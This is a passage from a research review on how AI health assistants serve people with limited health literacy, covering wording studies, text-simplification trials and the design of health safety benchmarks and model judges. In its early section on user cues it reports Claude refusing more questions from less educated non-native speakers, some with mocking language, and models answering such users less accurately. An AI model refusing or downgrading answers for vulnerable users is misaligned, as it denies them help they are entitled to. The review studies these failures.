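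People who ask in plain language don't seem easier to mislead in this way. The drop in agreement was 3.6 points for plain questions and 4.6 for technical ones, and the difference could easily be due to chance. But a person who has heard that a treatment is dangerous may well ask about it in those terms, and someone with limited health literacy is less likely to notice if the answer is biased in the same direction.

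The models contradicted themselves about 24% of the time even when the question hadn't changed. A tester who sent each version of a question once and compared the answers would mistake much of this variation for an effect of wording.

### Cues about the writer

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) ran an early test of whether models give some people worse answers than others, reported in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. They asked GPT-4, Claude Opus and a small Llama 3 model multiple-choice questions, 817 about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams. They put a short biography of the user before each question, varying the user's education, command of English and country of origin. The questions stayed the same, so any change in the answers came from the biography.

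All three models were less accurate on the misconception questions when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. Accuracy tended to be lowest for users with both traits. On the science questions, GPT-4's small drop for less educated users could have been due to chance.

Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when the question came without a user biography. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of those to less educated users. In one, Claude told the user that the terminology seemed to be outside "your life experiences in your small village".

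These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models are more than two years old, most of the questions weren't about health, and few people introduce themselves to an assistant with a biography. The researchers also acknowledge that some of their biographies were caricatures. No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on newer models, but several later studies put the cue about the user in the wording of the message, which is closer to how people use assistants.

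Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, changed the style of patients' messages while trying to keep the medical content the same. The messages came from a set of cancer cases and from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. The researchers asked GPT-4 and three other models whether the patient should manage the problem at home, see a clinician or have further tests or other resources. They also sent the unchanged messages again to see how often the advice changed by chance. The table shows how much more often the advice about managing at home changed when the style changed.

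| Change to the message | Advice changed | Wrongly changed to managing at home |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 points | 1.8 points |
| All lower case | 6.0 points | 4.6 points |
| Uncertain wording | 9.8 points | 2.3 points |
| Colourful, more dramatic wording | 12.9 points | 5.9 points |

A patient who doesn't use capital letters could therefore be more likely to be told wrongly that a problem can wait. However, the errors may not depend on what the message suggests about the writer. In a second test, on 1,333 diagnostic cases, typos lowered accuracy by about 7 points, but so did swapping the gender of patients whose gender was irrelevant to the diagnosis. Gourabathina and colleagues interpret their results as general brittleness. The uncertain and colourful versions are harder to interpret, because a small language model rewrote the messages and may have changed more than the tone. The study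 tested styles associated with anxiety, limited English and little experience with technology, not health literacy itself.

Two studies of general tasks suggest that the problem didn't end with those models. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote test questions in the styles of invented people. The styles of people described as having less than a high school education lowered scores by up to 25% and made up 9 of the 14 worst-performing styles. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) tested 34 openly available models on requests for help with writing, in versions ranging from fluent to much less fluent English. The least fluent requests got clearly worse responses. The models didn't copy spelling mistakes, but their vocabulary and organisation tended to match the user's. Matching the user in this way might make answers to health questions suitably simple, but it might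 also make them vague when the question is vague.

In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent test for health. They took 60 low-risk medical questions, on topics such as the HPV vaccine and osteoporosis, and wrote each in English and Chinese with signs of either high or low health literacy. The high-literacy versions used accurate medical terms and a clear structure, while the low-literacy versions were less technical and less organised. The researchers separately varied the tone between formal and colloquial. They sent 4,320 prompts to each of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and had another model score the answers from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

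The models answered the questions instead of refusing them, and two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers. But answers to the low-literacy versions left out more, scoring 0.12 points worse for oversimplification, 0.10 worse for completeness and 0.08 worse for practical next steps. All five models oversimplified more for the low-literacy wording, but the effect was small. A 0.12-point difference is equivalent to about one answer in eight being a full point worse. The gap between the best and worst models was nearly seven times as large (0.79 points), so for these questions a user's choice of assistant mattered much more than how they wrote. A colloquial tone made no difference to completeness, which suggests that users don't need to write formally to get a full answer.

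Some of this difference may be reasonable. One of the original questions asks about "osteoclast activation", the process by which certain cells break down bone. An answer that doesn't mention osteoclasts may be better for someone who asks why bones get weak with age, but the scoring counts the missing mechanism as a loss. Leaving out advice on what to do next is harder to defend. The study used only low-risk questions, so it doesn't show whether models leave out urgent warnings.

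Xu and colleagues then instructed the models to keep the medical content the same for everyone and adapt only the language. Oversimplification fell by about 8% for Claude and 6% for Qwen, but barely changed for GPT-5.4 and rose slightly for DeepSeek. These averages combine the high- and low-literacy versions, so they don't show whether the gap between them narrowed.

### Whether clarifying questions repair the loss

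When a model lacks a fact it needs, asking the user for it can greatly improve the answer. Abbasian and colleagues put a program between the user and the model that works out which facts would separate the possible diagnoses and asks about them. After up to five questions, the models named the right group of diagnoses in 79% to 81% of cases, up from between 27% and 46%. Exact diagnoses rose even more, from at most 11% to between 58% and 71%, but these counted only if the model also used the benchmark's own name for the disease. In a second test, on whether foods were safe for people with particular conditions, the benefits were smaller and less consistent. The comparison prompts in that test already included the patient's condition, so it provides little evidence about the value of asking.

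These results are for ideal patients, because the simulated patient always understood the question and gave the correct yes-or-no answer. The program ruled out any diagnosis that didn't fit, so one wrong answer could eliminate the right diagnosis. The woman with the blood pressure tablets, for example, might say that she hasn't started any new medicine, because she thinks of ramipril as a replacement for her old tablets. Wrong answers like this could be more common among people with limited health literacy. At hypothetical rates of 98% correct answers per question for people with adequate health literacy and 90% for people with limited health literacy, 90% of the first group (0.98⁵) and 59% of the second (0.90⁵) would answer five questions without a mistake, if errors are independent. Clarifying questions could therefore help everyone on average and still widen the gap between the two groups.

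Real users also have to notice the questions. Sayres and colleagues at Google ran four studies in which people asked prototype assistants about their own health. In the first, one assistant asked questions for several turns before giving its answer. All 10 participants answered questions from it, and 8 preferred it to an assistant that answered immediately. In the second, the assistant put its questions inside or after long answers, and only 1 of 10 participants answered any directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one took them as "rhetorical questions to consider".

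For the final study, the researchers moved the answer to a separate column so that the assistant's questions stood out. The 130 participants rated this assistant as more helpful and better tailored to them than an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which asked no questions in 90% of its first replies. They had no clear preference about which to use in future. The study measured satisfaction, but not whether participants got better advice. Most participants (61%) had a degree, and 61% said they were extremely confident filling out medical forms. The question about forms is a screen for health literacy, and the researchers could have used it to compare satisfaction by literacy level, but they reported only the overall results.

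Clarifying questions might also help when patients use everyday words. Asking "What name is on the box?" would probably recover much of what the antidepressant aid lost when patients talked about their morning pill. Shawon and colleagues recommend such questions but didn't test them. The wording would matter, since a person who can't name a drug may also struggle with "Are you taking an SSRI?" Sending a photo of the box may also be easier than copying the name.

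## What people understand and do after reading an assistant's answer

Even if an assistant gave everyone equally good answers, some people would understand them better than others. Assistants narrow the literacy gap if people with limited health literacy gain more from using them than other people do, and widen it if they gain less.

Assistants could plausibly narrow or widen the gap in understanding between people with limited health literacy and other users. A user can ask an assistant for simpler words as often as necessary, in private, without the shame that leads many people to hide their difficulties from a doctor. People who already read medical text easily benefit less from this. But to get help, users must also notice that an answer is unclear, think of a useful question and judge the reply, and people with limited health literacy are likely to find each of these harder.

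The change in the gap is simple arithmetic:

new gap = old gap − (gain for people with limited literacy − gain for everyone else)

An assistant can help people with limited health literacy understand more and still widen the gap between them and everyone else. Suppose 60% of people with limited health literacy and 80% of everyone else understand a leaflet. If an assistant's version raises these figures to 75% and 85%, the gap falls from 20 points to 10. If it raises them to 65% and 92%, the gap grows to 27 points. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to test comprehension, measure literacy and compare the gains at different literacy levels. Most of the studies below tested comprehension and several measured literacy, but only two examined how literacy related to scores both with and without AI.

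### Rewriting difficult text

The largest study is a randomised trial at Google, *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025). The 4,563 participants read short passages on one of six subjects. Some saw the originals, some saw versions rewritten by Gemini 1.5 Flash, and some saw both. The 31 passages included housing contracts, news about robotics and research articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. After each passage, participants answered two multiple-choice questions, each with five options.

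Readers of the rewritten passages got 48.2% of the questions right, compared with 44.3% for the originals. The gain was 14.6 points for the PubMed passages, but only 5.5 for finance and 3.5 for law. The overall gain was about the same when people couldn't look back at the text. After correcting for guesses with the formula given earlier, an estimated 35% of readers knew the answer after the rewritten text and 30% after the original, so most still didn't understand the point in question.

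Scores tended to improve most on the questions that people had found hardest. One passage described a lung disease in terms such as "diffuse interstitial fibrosis", which the rewritten version explained as widespread scarring. The share of correct answers about what happens to the lungs rose by 38 percentage points. This is encouraging for people with limited health literacy, but larger gains on hard questions don't necessarily mean larger gains for these readers. Chance also produces some of this pattern, because a question that happens to get an unusually low score from one group will usually get a higher score from another.

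Guidroz and colleagues didn't measure health literacy, and they reported no results by education. At most 3% of participants had not finished high school, and 86% said they were very or extremely confident about understanding complex written English. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI can make medical research easier for fairly confident readers, but it provides little evidence about other readers.

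The benefit also depends on what the AI text replaces. Google compared it with technical originals. Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, compared AI-written summaries of research papers with human-written plain-language summaries of the same papers. They recruited 150 readers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks. The readers rated the two kinds of summary about equally for simplicity, coherence and accuracy. But they answered more multiple-choice questions correctly after reading the human-written summaries, though there was no clear difference in what they wrote down from memory.

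All the AI summaries had better readability scores than the human ones, but people understood them less well. The readers' ratings didn't reflect this difference either. Readers gave the lowest simplicity ratings to the set of summaries for which the researchers had told the model to focus on simplicity. Three quarters of the readers had at least a bachelor's degree, and only one had not attended high school. The main comparison included people who had failed an attention check, which adds noise but shouldn't favour either kind of summary.

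These two results are compatible, because an AI version can be much clearer than a research article and still less clear than a good writer's summary. The models are also old, and a current one might match the human summaries.

### Hospital letters and scan reports

People with limited health literacy are more likely to need to understand a hospital letter than a research article. In *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, Bert, Rosset and colleagues (2026) compared a conventional discharge letter for an invented patient with chronic lung disease with GPT-4's rewrite of it. In 2023, they recruited medical and nursing students at the University of Turin, and adults through social media. Each person read one of the two letters.

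The 341 adults had a median score of 4 out of 5 with the AI letter and 2 with the original. For the 791 students, who read a longer letter, the medians were 4 and 3 out of 6. The AI letter made no clear difference to how many people found the date of the follow-up appointment, which both versions stated plainly. The Italian readability formula Gulpease scored the two versions of the adults' letter nearly the same (48.6 and 49.9), so an evaluator who relied on it would have missed a large improvement in understanding.

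People with no background in health care gained the most. Their median score rose from 1 to 3.5, while the median for people who had worked or studied in health care rose from 3 to 4. After adjustment for other traits, the gains were about 1.7 and 0.5 points, respectively. This is the clearest narrowing of a gap between groups in any of these studies, although the groups were defined by medical experience, not literacy.

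Less encouragingly, people with sufficient health literacy, according to the six-question European self-rating, scored higher than those with inadequate literacy whichever letter they read. Graduates outscored people with little schooling only among those who read the AI letter, which could mean that graduates gained more from it. However, at least three quarters of the people who read the original letter got no more than two questions right. When nearly everyone scores that low, there is little room for a gap between groups, so a better letter can produce one even if nobody scores worse.

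The researchers assigned letters based on whether a person's age was odd or even, which is less reliable than random assignment. About a quarter of the adults left before finishing the comprehension questions. If those who left had found the letters hardest, the results would understate the difficulty of both versions.

*Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients' Medical Comprehension* (Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test by asking people to answer in their own words. The participants were 48 actors who play patients in medical training at two German universities. Each read a conventional discharge letter and GPT-4's version of it, in random order, and could keep the letter open while answering. Doctors then marked whether each answer included points that matter for safety, such as a change in medication.

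| | Conventional letter | AI letter |
|---|---|---|
| All points stated in full | 38.5% | 45.7% |
| All points missed | 34.8% | 24.3% |
| Medication points stated in full | 50.8% | 66.9% |
| Follow-up tasks stated in full | 39.2% | 49.4% |

The AI letter helped most with medication and least with advice about lifestyle and managing the disease. People missed about a quarter of the points even with the AI letter in front of them.

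The comparison also slightly favors the AI letters. The doctors had chosen 72 points from the three original letters, but GPT-4 omitted five of them, and the researchers excluded those five from both sets of results. A patient who received only the AI letter couldn't have learned them. If the five counted as missed with the AI letter, and people had stated them as often as the other points with the original, the gain in points stated in full would shrink from about 7 percentage points to about 4.

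Holderried and colleagues didn't analyse their results by literacy. Of the 38 actors with demographic records, 24 had a university degree, and all had practice playing patients.

A more recent model produced a much smaller gain in Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026), *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*. The researchers gave ChatGPT 5.2 a brain scan report and asked, as a patient might, "Can you explain this radiology report in simple terms?" They then randomly assigned 803 people on Mechanical Turk to read either the original report or the explanation. Quiz scores averaged 5.78 out of 7 with the explanation and 5.61 with the original. The difference was significant in the researchers' rank-based test, but based on the published averages and spreads, the true difference in means could be anywhere from about zero to 0.36 points. Anxiety was almost the same in both groups.

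Asking for simpler words may still be useful despite the small effect. People who read the original scan report already got 80% of the quiz right, whereas most readers of the original letter in Turin got less than half right, so the scan report left much less room for improvement.

### Asking questions

In all these studies, someone other than the reader had decided to simplify the text. But the argument that assistants will narrow the gap depends on users being able to get what they need by asking.

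*RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 50 people with no medical training understood medical summaries. Participants first read three expert-written summaries from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. For three other reviews, they asked a chatbot built on GPT-5.2 at least three questions, then read a new summary it wrote in response. The average comprehension score was 9.03 for the expert summaries and 9.83 after the chatbot, though the true gain could be from about 0.2 to 1.4 points. Scores rose for 27 people and fell for 13.

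Most of the decreases were only one point. Five were larger, and in some of those cases the conversation had become speculative or moved away from the main findings.

Everyone used the chatbot last, so practice may explain some of the gain. The summaries also differed in length and style, and people could have learned from the conversation, the new summary or both. Neither health literacy nor education predicted how much a person gained. But most participants rarely needed help with medical materials, and all of them answered the numeracy question correctly, so the study couldn't compare people with high and low numeracy. Of the 128 people invited, 50 completed all the tasks, and those who found the reading hard may have been more likely to stop.

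The requirement to ask three questions also matters, because in ordinary use someone who doesn't know what to ask may ask nothing and so miss any benefit the conversation provides.

Tailoring an explanation to its reader can also make it less reliable. In a separate test, Chan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write summaries with and without a profile of the reader. They then had the same model check the explanations it had added against excerpts from research papers. It confirmed 64% of the explanations written without a profile and 51% of those written with one. An unconfirmed explanation isn't necessarily wrong, because the excerpts may not have covered it.

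*Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health* (Jang, Tran and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot with human teachers. Thirteen students each spent 15 minutes learning about a hospital discharge note that only their teacher could see. The four taught by the chatbot scored 72% on average, compared with 75% for the four taught by an expert and 65% for the five taught by a non-expert. With so few students, the researchers couldn't run a significance test. Each group had also averaged at least 33 out of 36 on the S-TOFHLA, a health literacy test given beforehand, so the experiment was more useful as a demonstration of the method than as evidence about people with limited literacy.

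Some direct evidence that conversation can help people with limited health literacy predates today's assistants. Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, cite a 2016 study by Timothy Bickmore and colleagues in which people with low health literacy used a conversational search tool to find clinical trials online, which they had previously been unable to do. Finding a suitable trial is a narrower task than understanding advice about symptoms.

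### Feeling that one has understood

Some studies only ask people whether they understood. *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations* (Seo, Yook and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised experiments on digital therapeutics, software programs that treat a health condition. GPT-4o simplified manufacturers' descriptions of one program for insomnia and another for nicotine dependence. In each experiment, 500 Korean adults with a relevant problem read either the original or the simplified description.

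Seo and colleagues had people rate their own understanding of the insomnia program on a scale from 0 to 4. Ratings rose by 0.32 points after the simplified description and 0.04 after the original. For nicotine dependence, the gains were 0.25 and 0.03. The researchers asked no factual questions, so people may have understood more or only felt that they did. The simplified descriptions also had clearer paragraphs and emphasised key points, while the originals appeared as plain text, so formatting may explain some of the difference. The researchers collected only age and sex, so the results can't be compared by literacy or education.

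Much smaller studies with the same weakness are still appearing. *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (Kafle, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a diabetes tool that rewrites an answer up to three times to lower it to a sixth-grade Flesch-Kincaid score. Ten people rated its answers for ease, trustworthiness and satisfaction, but nobody tested what they understood.

An evaluator could use readers' ratings to choose between drafts, but not to measure a literacy gap. Guo and colleagues found that readers did slightly better on the questions when they had given a summary higher ratings, after allowing for differences between readers. Chan and colleagues found no correlation between people's ratings and their comprehension scores. These findings are compatible because a reader may be able to tell which of two texts is clearer to her, even if her ratings don't show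 whether she understands more than another reader.

Clearer text can also make people more confident without improving their understanding by much. In Google's trial, confidence rose in most subject areas, including those with only modest gains in correct answers. In Turin, readers' median rating of their ability to follow the letter's instructions without further explanation rose from 2 to 4 out of 5. More confidence is good for people who understood the letter, but at least a quarter of those who read the AI version got no more than two of the five questions right. Any of them who felt confident would have had little reason to ring the hospital for an explanation.

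### Trust, checking and acting on advice

An assistant's answer can be easy to understand but wrong. Degachi and colleagues tested whether people check the answers they get. In their study, 57 people in the European Union and the UK read one of two scripted conversations about coffee and heart health. Both conversations gave the same information, but the assistant sounded friendly in one, with emojis and jokes, and scientific in the other. One of the assistant's three answers contained an error, and each answer linked to pages with accurate information. People then answered three true-or-false questions, with a small bonus for each correct answer.

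Two thirds of the participants (38) clicked no links. One said that a chatbot is for getting "information in one place". Another was satisfied because the answer came with links, but hadn't opened them. For people who don't open links, a link can increase trust in a wrong answer without helping them correct it.

Health literacy had no detectable effect on how often people agreed with the assistant or answered correctly. But only 17 participants had low health literacy, and they answered just three questions each, so the study could easily have missed a sizeable difference.

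It did find that the effect of literacy on clicking depended on the assistant's tone. People with low health literacy clicked more often when the assistant sounded scientific. With the friendly version, they clicked less often than people with high health literacy. Degachi and colleagues suggest that the scientific version may have been hard to follow, which gave people a reason to look further. If so, making an answer easier to understand could make people with limited health literacy less likely to check it. This is worth testing again, but the evidence is weak because two tones and three literacy levels divide the 57 people into groups of about ten, and four people opened source pages more than 20 times each.

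Some participants also reasoned badly from what they had read. One read a correct answer that listed headache and fatigue as symptoms, decided that these could cause dizziness, and got a question about dizziness wrong. Another read the false statement that more than 600 mg of caffeine raises the risk of heart disease, decided that 500 mg was close enough, and got the caffeine question right. Scoring only their true-or-false answers would classify the first participant as misled and the second as well informed.

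An online survey by Yun and Bickmore (2025) covers what people do outside an experiment. Of the 297 respondents, only 63 had used AI chatbots for health information. Of these 63, 12 (19%) had cross-checked what the chatbot told them, and 30 (48%) had followed its advice. With so few users, the true rates could be roughly 11% to 30% for cross-checking and 36% to 60% for following advice.

Both rates were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums and social media. Some people may not have checked the advice because they didn't plan to act on it. Following advice without checking it is dangerous, but these two percentages don't show how many people did that. The survey also relies on people's own accounts, and chatbot use for health has grown a great deal since then.

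### Whether the gap widens or narrows

Five of these studies measured health literacy, but they offer much less information about people with limited literacy than their total number of participants suggests.

| Study | Measure | Literacy of participants | Result by literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bert and colleagues, 341 adults | HLS-EU, 6 questions | Lower than among the students | Sufficient literacy predicted higher scores with both letters |
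| Alarifi and colleagues, 803 people | S-TOFHLA | 75 inadequate, 509 marginal, 219 adequate | Benefit of the AI text not reported by literacy |
| Degachi and colleagues, 57 people | HLS-EU, 16 questions | 17 low, 18 middle, 22 high | No clear difference in reliance or accuracy |
| Chan and colleagues, 50 people | Self-ratings and one numeracy question | Mostly adequate | No clear difference in scores or gains |
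| Jang and colleagues, 13 students | S-TOFHLA | Group averages of 33 to 36 out of 36 | Too few people to compare |

In the brain scan trial, 584 participants scored as having less than adequate health literacy, far more than in any of the others. But over 80% of the trial's participants had a university degree, and most did well on the quiz even with the original report. Participants received 25 cents for a survey that included the 36 fill-in-the-gap items of the S-TOFHLA, so many low scores may reflect people rushing through it. If the scores are genuine, the trial already has the data to show how much the AI text helped each literacy band, and those results would be worth publishing.

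A small study that finds no clear change in the gap between people with limited health literacy and everyone else doesn't show that the gap stayed the same. Suppose researchers randomly assign 800 people to an original or an AI version, 20% of them have limited health literacy, and about 60% answer a given question correctly. The estimated change in the gap would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 17 percentage points. Even if the AI version halved a 20-point gap, the trial would probably not detect it, and the studies with 57 or 50 people were much less likely to detect a change of that size.

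The evidence slightly favors the view that AI rewriting narrows the gap between confident and less confident readers when the original text is very hard. People without a health care background gained the most in Turin, and answers to the hardest questions improved the most in Google's trial. Neither result directly concerns health literacy, but both fit the idea that confident readers have less to gain from clearer text.

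It is unclear whether assistants help people with limited health literacy who have to steer the conversation themselves. The chatbot in Chan's study seems to have helped, but the participants were mostly good readers who had to ask questions. Assistants may well narrow the gap in understanding for people who ask for simpler words and widen it for those who don't realise they need to.

These studies also tested people in a research setting, usually on someone else's illness. The patients at the Mannheim clinic described earlier asked a voice chatbot about their own care, but the researchers recorded only how well the patients felt they had understood. *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* sets out two randomised trials, AI-INFOCARE and AI-MEDTALK, in which patients receive a plain version of their own medical documents before they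 see a doctor. When the trial team wrote the plan, they knew of no completed randomised trial that had done this with medically checked AI translations before real consultations. They mention a German trial, PALLADS, that was already recruiting to test whether AI-simplified discharge summaries help patients take a more active part in their care.

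## How safety evaluations rate answers, and which users they assume

In most safety evaluations of health assistants, a doctor or a language model rates the answers without testing them on users. The rating therefore depends on an assumption about who will read the answer. If the assumed reader is careful and well informed, an answer that would mislead other people may pass.

### Physician rubrics

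The best-known evaluation of this kind is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 clinical and patient-facing conversations, and physicians wrote the scoring criteria (*MDIA*, 2026). Each criterion describes something an answer should or shouldn't do and carries positive or negative points (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). The language model GPT-4.1 then checks whether the answer meets each criterion.

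For example, a rubric for the 68-year-old woman who feels faint might give 8 points for telling her to contact a doctor the same day if she faints, 5 for asking about her other medicines, and −8 for telling her to stop the tablets. An answer that meets only the first criterion gets 8 of the 13 available points. The score is the same whether the advice about fainting comes in the first line or the ninth paragraph, unless a physician added a criterion for where it appears.

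The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* lists communication quality as one of HealthBench's five scoring categories. This category could take a reader's health literacy into account, but only to the extent that physicians can judge what patients will find clear. The developers of PEMAT, the checklist described earlier, found that professionals' ratings of understandability hardly predicted what readers understood, at least among people with adequate health literacy.

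Rubrics also tend to favour long answers, because adding a correct point can raise the score even if it makes the urgent advice harder to find. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) had physicians write 30 criteria for each of 2,500 Chinese cases. Physicians' answers to a sample of the cases met 34% of the criteria, while 11 leading models met between 40% and 52% across the benchmark. The comparison is rough, because physicians marked the physicians' answers and a model marked the rest, but the models probably benefited from writing more. In *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, experts' answers averaged 94 words, while typical model answers ran from 200 to 500.

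HealthBench Professional, a successor to HealthBench, adjusts its scores for length, but its 525 tasks come from physicians' conversations, so the assumed reader is a clinician. *InclusionMed* (2026) selected four benchmarks from 388 candidates and added its own private one, but none of the five is mainly about helping patients and the public. It dropped the original HealthBench because the scores no longer separated models well. On HealthBench Professional, all ten leading models did better on patient communication than on any other type of expertise, but the answers were written for clinicians, and the test didn't measure whether a patient would understand them.

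Some rubrics consider differences between users. Zheng and colleagues label 1,004 of their cases as lay-facing and 1,496 as professional-facing, and compare results for the two. But "lay" covers everyone from a retired engineer to someone who can't read a prescription label. *WHBench* has criteria for social determinants of health and for avoiding bias, and its developers believe these make up the first dedicated equity dimension in a medical benchmark for language models. An answer could meet both criteria and still be too hard for many women to follow.

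Developers often include benchmark results in the model card or system card they publish with a new model. According to *MeditronFO* (2026), OpenAI's card for gpt-oss-120b, an older open model, lists separate HealthBench scores for the full set, a hard subset and a set of consensus criteria. These scores cover different sets of conversations and criteria, not different groups of users, so they can't show whether the model performs worse for users with limited health literacy.

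### Doctors who look for unsafe answers

HealthBench can penalise only the mistakes that its physicians anticipated, whereas experts doing red-teaming look for anything that might go wrong. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots 222 questions based on common web searches, such as "How do I get rid of my child's phlegm cough?", in late 2024. Physicians judged between 5% (Claude) and about 13% (GPT-4o and Llama) of the answers unsafe, meaning they could harm a patient who acted on them. These models are two years old, so the percentages are a poor guide to the safety of current assistants.

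The physicians could also mark an answer as poorly written, for example if it used technical language that "a typical patient would not understand" or put vital information at the end of a very long reply. This was the least common problem they found. However, this standard assumes an average patient, so an answer that meets it may still be too difficult for one reader in five.

Physicians may also have different patients in mind. One objected to an answer about clearing mucus from a child's throat because it suggested offering water without warning that water can kill a young infant. The physician commented that nobody should assume parents know this, because infants have died after being given water. Another physician might have thought the danger too obvious to mention. Only one physician rated each answer, so the study can't show how often physicians would have disagreed. Draelos and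 colleagues worry that people with limited health literacy may get worse advice, but they didn't compare literacy groups.

### Written cases

Evaluators can also test an assistant on vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented patients with an agreed correct response. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) used 60 vignettes to test ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI had launched in January. They ran each vignette under 16 conditions, which gave 960 answers.

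ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. For example, it advised patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see someone within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. It did recognise classic emergencies such as stroke. In borderline cases, its advice was much more likely to change when family or friends had played down the symptoms, and the change was usually toward less urgent care. The patient's race, sex and barriers to care made no clear difference, although the study couldn't rule out effects large enough to matter.

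Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, objected that the test resembled an exam. The assistant had to choose A, B, C or D, was told not to use its background knowledge and couldn't ask questions. They attributed the failures to this format. The format also matters for health literacy, because the assistant can't ask about facts the user left out, and scoring a single letter doesn't measure whether anyone would have understood the advice.

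Newer models have done better on other cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* collected 150 answers to respiratory questions from each of three models. In the 50 high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough 8% of the time, compared with 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. The questions were different, so these results don't show how much ChatGPT has improved.

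Clinicians who write vignettes know which facts matter and decide which to include, so the assumed user is unusually good at describing symptoms. Researchers could add versions that describe the same illness in a less informed patient's words. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* mentions plans to extend the ChatGPT Health tests to children's care, medication safety and languages other than English. Testing in other languages would measure something related to health literacy but separate from it.

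### A reader who believes everything and misreads nothing

Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues (2025) developed Google's framework for health assistants while testing an assistant for Fitbit users. Their paper, *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models*, explicitly tells clinical raters to "assume the user accepts the information in the response as true" and acts on it. Raters then judge how much harm would follow and how likely that harm is.

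Assuming that users follow the advice on the screen is cautious about trust, because a rater can't excuse a dangerous answer by supposing that the user would check it first. But it is also optimistic, because it implies that users understand the advice correctly. An accurate warning that half of readers misunderstand would get the same harm rating as one that everybody understands.

The framework lists health literacy under fairness, but none of its questions for human raters is about it. Software monitored readability and length instead. Another group of 18 raters, all between 20 and 40 with at least a bachelor's degree, judged qualities such as helpfulness and tone. They may not have noticed what an older or less educated user would find confusing.

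Let *u* be the share of answers that raters correctly identify as unsafe, and *m* the share of the remaining answers that a group of users seriously misunderstands. If an unsafe answer is risky however people read it, then:

share of answers that put the user at risk = *u* + (1 − *u*) × *m*

With the invented rates used at the start, *u* is 5%, and *m* is 15% for people with limited health literacy and 3% for everyone else. The total risk is 19.3% for the first group and 7.9% for the second, but the safety evaluation's figure is 5% for both. If a better model reduces *u* to 1%, the totals fall to 15.9% and 4.0%. The evaluation's figure has fallen by four fifths, while the risk to people with limited health literacy has fallen by less than a fifth. As answers become more accurate, misunderstanding makes up a larger share of the remaining risk, so evaluators who rate only the text will miss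 a larger share of it.

### How far to trust a model judge

Having doctors rate thousands of answers is expensive, so evaluators often use a model judge, a language model that scores answers against written instructions. According to The Decoder, OpenAI found that GPT-4.1's decisions on HealthBench agreed with doctors' decisions about as well as doctors agreed with each other.

Scores can also depend on which model grades the answers. *MeditronFO* used another model, Gemma-4-31B, to grade HealthBench answers. On the consensus criteria, Gemma scored gpt-oss-120b 6.4 points lower than OpenAI had reported using GPT-4.1. It was more lenient on criteria that physicians had written for a single conversation. Changing the judge could therefore make an assistant seem safer or less safe when the assistant itself hasn't changed.

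The criteria can be faulty too. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) finds flaws throughout the rubrics of three clinical benchmarks, and argues that a rubric isn't a valid measure just because a physician wrote it. One problem is a criterion that bundles several requirements. Suppose a criterion gives 10 points for telling the woman both not to stop her tablets suddenly and to contact a doctor if she faints. An answer with only the first instruction gets nothing. If the evaluator splits the criterion into two worth 5 points each, the same answer gets 5.

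Written guidelines can help raters agree, but they can also lead raters to make the same mistake. In Winslow and colleagues' tests of human raters, agreement was close to chance without written guidelines (0.05 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and 0.75 with them. If all the raters assume that the user understands the answer, they can agree perfectly and still miss every misunderstanding.

A judge can also check whether an answer mentions fainting much more easily than it can predict how safe the answer is for a particular person. Good results on checking are weak evidence that a judge can predict safety, which is the task that matters in the next two studies.

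### The same answer, rated for different people

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much a safety rating changes when the judge knows who asked. They wrote questions about health and money based on Reddit posts and left out all personal details. The health questions covered weight, mental health, risky habits such as drinking, and family care.

They then recruited people who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advice to invent clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. Each profile had 14 details, including age, income, education, health and technical literacy. They kept three profiles for each vulnerability level and topic, so the health questions had 12 highly vulnerable profiles.

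GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without seeing any profile. OpenAI's o3 then judged every answer in two ways. For the context-blind rating, it saw only the question and answer. For the context-aware rating, it also saw a profile and judged how safe the answer was for that person. Both times it scored the likelihood of harm, its severity and the adequacy of the answer's warnings, then combined these into a safety score from 1 to 7. A score of 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe". The average scores for health advice were:

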